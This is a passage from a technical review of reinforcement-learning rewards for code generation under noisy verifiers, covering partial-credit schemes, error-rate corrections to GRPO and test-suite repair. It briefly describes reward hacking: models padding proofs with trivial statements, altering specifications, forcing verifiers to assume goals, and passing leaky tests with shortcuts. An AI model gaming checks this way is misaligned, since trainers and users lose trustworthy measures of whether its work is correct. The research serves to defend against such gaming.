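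The limits α and β have less effect than they appear to. When the verifier rejects every response in a group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels α, just as it cancels the scale of the stepped reward. HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The same division would cancel this factor. Tao and colleagues report that the factor raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0%, so either their implementation differs from standard GRPO or the gain has another cause.

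In mixed groups, α does matter. Suppose a test suite accepts one wrong program and rejects seven others, three of which are correct. Suppose also that the reward model gives the three correct programs the top score and the four wrong programs that were rejected the bottom score. The table shows the GRPO advantages with β = 0.05.

| Reward | Accepted wrong program | Rejected correct programs | Rejected wrong programs |
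|---|---|---|---|
| Binary or VeriGate | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| HERO, α = 0.05 | +2.62 | −0.20 | −0.51 |
| HERO, α = 0.2 | +2.30 | +0.28 | −0.79 |

A wider range lets the reward model partly offset a false negative. This fits the experiments, in which α = 0.05 worked best on easily checked problems and 0.1 or 0.2 on mixed ones. But as long as the two ranges don't overlap, no permitted setting can score a rejected correct program above an accepted wrong one. If the suite accepts all eight programs, HERO can still give the correct ones higher rewards, which neither VeriGate nor the stepped reward can do. The drawback is that HERO also produces an update when all eight programs are correct, based on whatever other qualities the reward model scores highly.

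### Dense rewards from a program verifier

Dense rewards can come from a program verifier instead of a learned model. A program verifier is software that tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. It splits the proof into proof obligations, such as showing that a result is within bounds or that a loop ends, and reports which ones it could not prove. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn these reports into partial credit.

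For each category of obligation j, let Nⱼ be the number that the problem requires and eⱼ the number of failures the verifier reports. The partial score is

Ω = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), with rⱼ = max(0, Nⱼ − eⱼ) / Nⱼ.

When the model has to write both the code and the proof, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety obligations have a weight of 0.5. Postconditions state what must be true when the program finishes, while safety obligations are requirements such as staying within an array's bounds. Suppose a problem has two postconditions and four safety obligations. A program that fails one of each scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75)/1.5, or 0.58.

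Full verification adds 2, so this is also a stepped reward, but it gives more partial credit than the one in RobustTests. An approach that verifies with probability p and otherwise scores zero earns 3p on average, so it beats a safe partial proof worth 0.8 when p exceeds 27%. The threshold for the stepped reward with a sound suite was 15%.

Several rules block the exploits that affected learned scorers. Ma and colleagues fix the counts Nⱼ before the model starts, so padding a program with easily proved statements earns nothing. A program loses 1 point and the verification bonus if it changes the specification, and 3 points if it makes the verifier assume what it should prove. The model can submit repeatedly and keeps its best score, but it loses 0.25 points for resubmitting an unchanged program.

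On problems from DafnyBench, a collection of programs in the verification language Dafny, training with partial credit raised the share of fully verified solutions from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with a binary reward and otherwise identical settings raised it to only 71.0%. Both results count only complete proofs, so more lenient grading does not explain the 22.5-point difference. This difference is far larger than any gain from partial credit for unit tests in the studies above, probably in part because a proved obligation holds for all inputs, whereas a passed test covers one.

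The approach needs a formal specification, which contest problems lack. Ma and colleagues also used SWE-Proof, which adds specifications, with a median length of 117 lines, to bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects. When the model also had to submit a patch for the project, training raised the share of patches that passed the project's withheld tests from 59.6% to 72.5%.

Specifications can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 findings in five formal-proof benchmarks, ranging from statements true of almost anything to statements no one can prove. A specification that is too weak rewards wrong programs, as a leaky test suite does, and an impossible condition penalizes correct programs, as a bad test does. If one of the two postconditions in the earlier example is impossible, a correct program scores 0.67 and never gets the bonus. A program that does nothing scores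 0.33 if it fails both postconditions but no safety obligation, so the partial score still ranks the correct program higher.

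## Correcting the errors instead of shaping the reward

Partial credit changes what earns a reward but leaves the verifier's errors in place. Trainers can instead adjust the model's updates to account for the verifier's known error rates, or they can repair the test suites.

### Two corrections for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. (This is a different team from the one that built *CodeContests-O*.) As before, a is the false negative rate, b is the false positive rate, and J = 1 − a − b. The verdict r is 1 for an accepted program and 0 for a rejected one, so r averages b + J for a correct program and b for a wrong one. The backward correction inverts this relationship:

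corrected reward = (r − b) / J.

It needs both error rates. Its average is 1 for correct programs and 0 for wrong ones, as with a perfect verifier.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies each program's contribution to the gradient by a weight:

a if the verifier accepts the program, and a − 1 if it rejects it.

The table gives the values for a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the rates in the paper's main simulation.

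| Rule | Accepted | Rejected | Average, correct program | Average, wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Backward | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.70 |

Under the forward correction, correct programs get no push on average and wrong ones get a negative push of size J. The probabilities of all possible programs add up to 1, so making wrong programs less likely makes correct ones more likely.

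The backward correction becomes unstable when the verifier is poor, because its two values are 1/J apart. That gap is 1.43 here but would be 10 if J were 0.1, so each wrong verdict would cause a much larger error in the update. The forward correction's two values are always 1 apart.

### Why GRPO cancels a simple correction

Both corrections multiply the verdict by a positive number and add a constant. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group mean, and the multiplier when it divides by the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts three programs in a group of eight, the backward rewards have a mean of 0.393 and a standard deviation of 0.692. The advantage is (1.286 − 0.393)/0.692 = +1.29 for accepted programs and −0.77 for rejected ones, the same as without the correction. The forward weights give the same advantages.

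For the backward correction, Cai and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of the other rollouts and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. With a divisor of 1, the three accepted programs get +1.02 each and the others get −0.61. For the forward correction, they use the weights directly, without subtracting a group mean or dividing by the standard deviation.

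With a single pair of error rates for all problems, these corrections only rescale or shift the training signal. The backward version divides the RLOO advantage by J, since b still cancels. The forward weight equals r − (1 − a), the raw verdict minus a constant. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant does not change the expected gradient, but argue that it matters in practice because of small batches, clipping (a limit on the size of each update) and the KL penalty. Their uncorrected runs used ordinary GRPO, so some of the measured gain may come from dropping the division by the standard deviation rather than from knowing the error rates.

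El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, keep the division but estimate what the standard deviation would have been with clean rewards. If c is the group's mean corrected reward, the new divisor is the square root of

variance of the corrected rewards − [c × a(1 − a) + (1 − c) × b(1 − b)] / J².

The subtracted term is the variance that the verifier's errors add. This correction changes how strongly different groups count, sometimes for the worse. With the same error rates and one accepted program out of eight, that program's advantage rises from +2.65 under ordinary GRPO to about +4.85. But when b is 10%, eight wrong programs produce exactly one acceptance 38% of the time, so the correction can greatly amplify a false positive.

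### Estimating the false negative rate

A trainer cannot measure a from the verdicts alone. Cai and colleagues estimate it during training by sending each rejected answer, with a probability of 10%, to a second verifier called TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. If TinyV overturns L rejections and the sampling probability is s, the estimated number of false negatives is L/s, and

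estimated a = (L/s) / (L/s + number of accepted answers).

Suppose the main verifier accepts 400 of 1,024 answers. About 10% of the 624 rejected answers, or 62, go to TinyV. If TinyV overturns 10 of them, the estimate is 100 false negatives among 500 correct answers, or a = 0.2. Because 10 is a small count, the trainer smooths the estimate by combining 90% of the previous value with 10% of the new one.

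The formula assumes that every accepted answer is correct and that the second verifier makes no mistakes. If TinyV also accepted a tenth of the wrong answers it checked, it would overturn about five more rejections and the estimate would rise to 0.27. The assumption about accepted answers holds better for rule-based mathematics checkers, which rarely accept a wrong answer, than for test suites with few tests.

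### What the corrections gained

With real errors from a mathematics checker, the forward correction raised average pass@1 on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The table shows Cai and colleagues' results in percent. "Rechecking" means sending a sample of rejections to TinyV and leaving the gradient formula unchanged.

| Model | Checker only | Rechecking | Rechecking and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
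| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Rechecking alone lowered the average for three of the four models, so the overturned verdicts don't explain the improvement. The full method's effect on pass@8 was less consistent, raising it for two models and slightly lowering it for the other two.

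The effect was much larger in a simulation where the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, and 31.2% and 31.9% after training with the backward and forward corrections, respectively. J was positive for both formats, so under the theory of random errors, even uncorrected training should have helped. Something else evidently went wrong in the uncorrected run, and the corrected runs may have avoided it for reasons unrelated to the error rates.

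The results for noise-corrected GRPO raise a similar doubt. With error rates of a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.84% to 71.04% on GSM8K, above the 65.69% it reached with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization, a restraint that helps a model generalize. But they used Dr. GRPO for this comparison, and in Dr. GRPO the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/0.7. That is equivalent to raising the learning rate by 43% and weakening the KL penalty by 30%, which restrains the model less. An uncorrected run with those two settings would show whether the error rates contributed anything.

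Their GRPO experiments also happen to show how much results vary between runs. GRPO cancels the simple correction, so training with it should have matched uncorrected training. Instead, it scored 3.65 points lower with one learned verifier and 0.76 points higher with another. The full correction's gains of 2.65 and 2.81 points may therefore be partly chance.

The evidence for code is thinner. El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small models on APPS, using a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23.3% of correct ones. The correction raised accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% for one model and from 8.55% to 8.68% for the other. They estimated the error rates on 20% of the training problems, where they knew the correct programs and created wrong ones by adding bugs, but a trained model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than planted bugs.

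### Why these corrections do not fix a bad test

The corrections assume random errors, such as those from a flaky machine, but a bad test causes errors only on the problem it belongs to. Suppose one problem in five has a test that every correct program fails, all other suites are perfect, and the model writes equally many correct programs for each problem. The overall rates are a = 0.2 and b = 0, so J = 0.8. The backward correction raises the reward for a correct program from 1 to 1.25 on the sound problems, where the verdicts were already right, while every program on the faulty problems still gets zero.

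Estimating the rates separately for each problem doesn't help. On a faulty problem a = 1 and J = 0, so the backward formula divides by zero. The forward correction also fails if it uses the overall rate, since it gives every program in the group, correct or not, a weight of −0.8. These updates average out over many groups, but each one adds noise. The verdicts on such a problem contain no information about which programs are correct, so no formula that uses only the verdicts can identify them.

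When bad tests reject only certain correct programs, correcting for the error rate can still leave a bias. In the earlier quotient problem, the trainer could know the exact share of correct programs that were rejected and still teach the model to print fewer digits. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on how closely the errors are related to the way an answer is written. When that relationship is strong, they recommend combining the correction with a better verifier.

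*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports the closest experimental test. When the references for half of the mathematics problems were the model's own wrong answers, the forward correction did about as well as ordinary GRPO, and both scored more than 3% below a model trained on clean data on the MATH-500 benchmark. Gupta and Joshi add that the correction had access to the true error rate.

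Rechecking can recover a signal from a bad test because it adds new information, but a 10% sample is small. If a group of eight programs contains three correct ones and the suite rejects all eight, there is only a 27% chance that at least one correct program is rechecked. If the recheck overturns one rejection, GRPO gives that program +2.65 and the other two correct programs −0.38 each. Rechecking every program in groups that the suite rejects entirely would address this problem better, provided that the second verifier rarely accepts wrong programs.

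### Repairing the suite before training

The earlier test-making pipelines include two kinds of repair, input validators and comparisons between several known solutions. The comparisons catch most of the damaging tests if the solutions are varied enough, but they miss any mistake that the solutions share.

Training with these methods has produced modest gains. The gain of 0.7 to 2.6 points from the validated *CodeContests+* suites came from problems whose suites correctly judged at least 90% of correct submissions and at least 90% of incorrect ones. To select these problems, Wang and colleagues ran programs more than 300 million times on 25,000 processor cores. A language model can write the validators from the problem statement alone, but checking the repaired suites at this scale requires a large archive of submissions with known verdicts.

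He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with binary reward on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, the model's pass@1 was 38.48% before training, 36.95% after training with TACO's tests, and 39.42% after training with the new ones. Pass@10 differed much more, at 57.14% with TACO's tests and 64.76% with the new ones. Training on TACO's poorer tests seems to have made the model somewhat less reliable, although one percentage point of pass@1 here corresponds to only about one problem.

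*CodeContests-O* adds a feedback loop. Cai and colleagues have GPT-5 write a test generator and a checker for each problem, then run the tests on programs known to be right or wrong. GPT-5 gets a report of the correct programs that failed, the wrong ones that passed, and any crashes, then edits the faulty parts of the generator and the commands that run it. The loop ends after three rounds, or earlier if the suite accepts at least 95% of the correct programs and rejects at least 90% of the wrong ones.

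The first round raised the share of correct programs accepted from 86.04% to 89.20%, and the next two hardly changed it. The share of wrong programs rejected rose more gradually, from 89.42% to 90.89% over the three rounds. These figures may be slightly too high because the programs used for feedback were also part of the evaluation. The table compares the final suites with others and gives the LiveCodeBench score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on each. All figures are percentages.

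| Training suites | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2 | 81.5 | 27.10 |
| *CodeContests+*, 25 tests on average | 85.7 | 86.0 | 26.52 |
| *CodeContests+*, 97 tests on average | 83.8 | 89.4 | 29.61 |
| HardTests | 68.1 | 89.2 | 26.54 |
| *CodeContests-O* | 89.4 | 90.9 | 34.57 |

The paper's headline gain of 9.52 points is over the starting model, which scored 25.05%. The gain over the best competing suites is about 5 points. Accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones both seem to matter. The larger *CodeContests+* suites caught more wrong programs than the smaller ones and produced a better model, even though they rejected slightly more correct programs. HardTests caught almost as many wrong programs as the larger *CodeContests+* suites but rejected far more correct ones, and its model scored 3 points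 lower. However, HardTests also contains different problems, and there is only one score per dataset.

Known solutions can also be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a new test suite for one problem lowered the pass rate of supposedly correct solutions by 7.33 percentage points. Manual inspection showed that the test responsible for the drop was valid and that the solutions had bugs. Automatically deleting every test that a known solution fails would have discarded this valid test. For other problems, the new tests were at fault, and removing the worst ones kept a useful problem in the dataset.

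Repair can also address false positives, which partial credit cannot. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes 5,351 repository tasks whose tests accepted shortcuts. The researchers repaired 4,909 of the suites by adding checks. Each check had to accept the reference fix and follow from the bug report or the project's established behaviour. They then trained on the same 4,889 tasks with either the original or the repaired tests. The model scored 59.1 after 200 steps with the repaired tests, but never exceeded 55.5 in 350 steps with the original ones.

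This result contrasts with Zhang's finding that leaky MBPP tests barely reduced accuracy. *Arctic-SWE* used test suites that shortcuts were known to beat, and repository tasks give a model more ways to pass a test without fixing the bug.

Careful human correction can bring even larger gains. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries and corrected errors in 372 of them. One researcher proposed each correction and another verified it. Five models performed 5% to 12% worse when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Because the errors occurred naturally, this result is stronger evidence about persistent errors than simulations with random flips.

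### Which remedy fits which error

Each remedy depends on a different source of information about what is correct.

| Remedy | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward correction | The average effect of random errors in both directions | Persistent errors | Both error rates |
| Forward correction | The average effect of random errors | Persistent errors | The false negative rate |
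| Rechecking rejections | False negatives, random or persistent | False positives | A second verifier |
| Input validators | Persistent errors from invalid inputs | Missing tests and overlooked constraints | A complete problem statement |
| Comparing known solutions | Persistent errors from wrong expected outputs | Missing tests and shared bugs | Several independent correct solutions |
| Feedback from right and wrong programs | Persistent errors in both directions | Mistakes that none of the programs reveal | Many programs with reliable verdicts |
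| Stepped reward | Some persistent false negatives | False positives | Results for each test |

When a flaky machine causes random errors, rerunning failed programs may be simpler than correcting the gradient. If a correct program fails by chance 5% of the time, it fails two independent runs only 0.25% of the time. Rerunning also gives wrong programs another chance to pass, so it is unsuitable when they sometimes pass by luck.

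When known solutions exist, repairing test suites is a more direct remedy for persistent errors than partial credit, and a trainer can concentrate on the worst suites, as in Zhang's audit. Partial credit needs no outside information and can be added to a repaired suite. Zhang and colleagues combined the two in RobustTests, where adding the validator under binary reward improved results more than any switch to the stepped reward.
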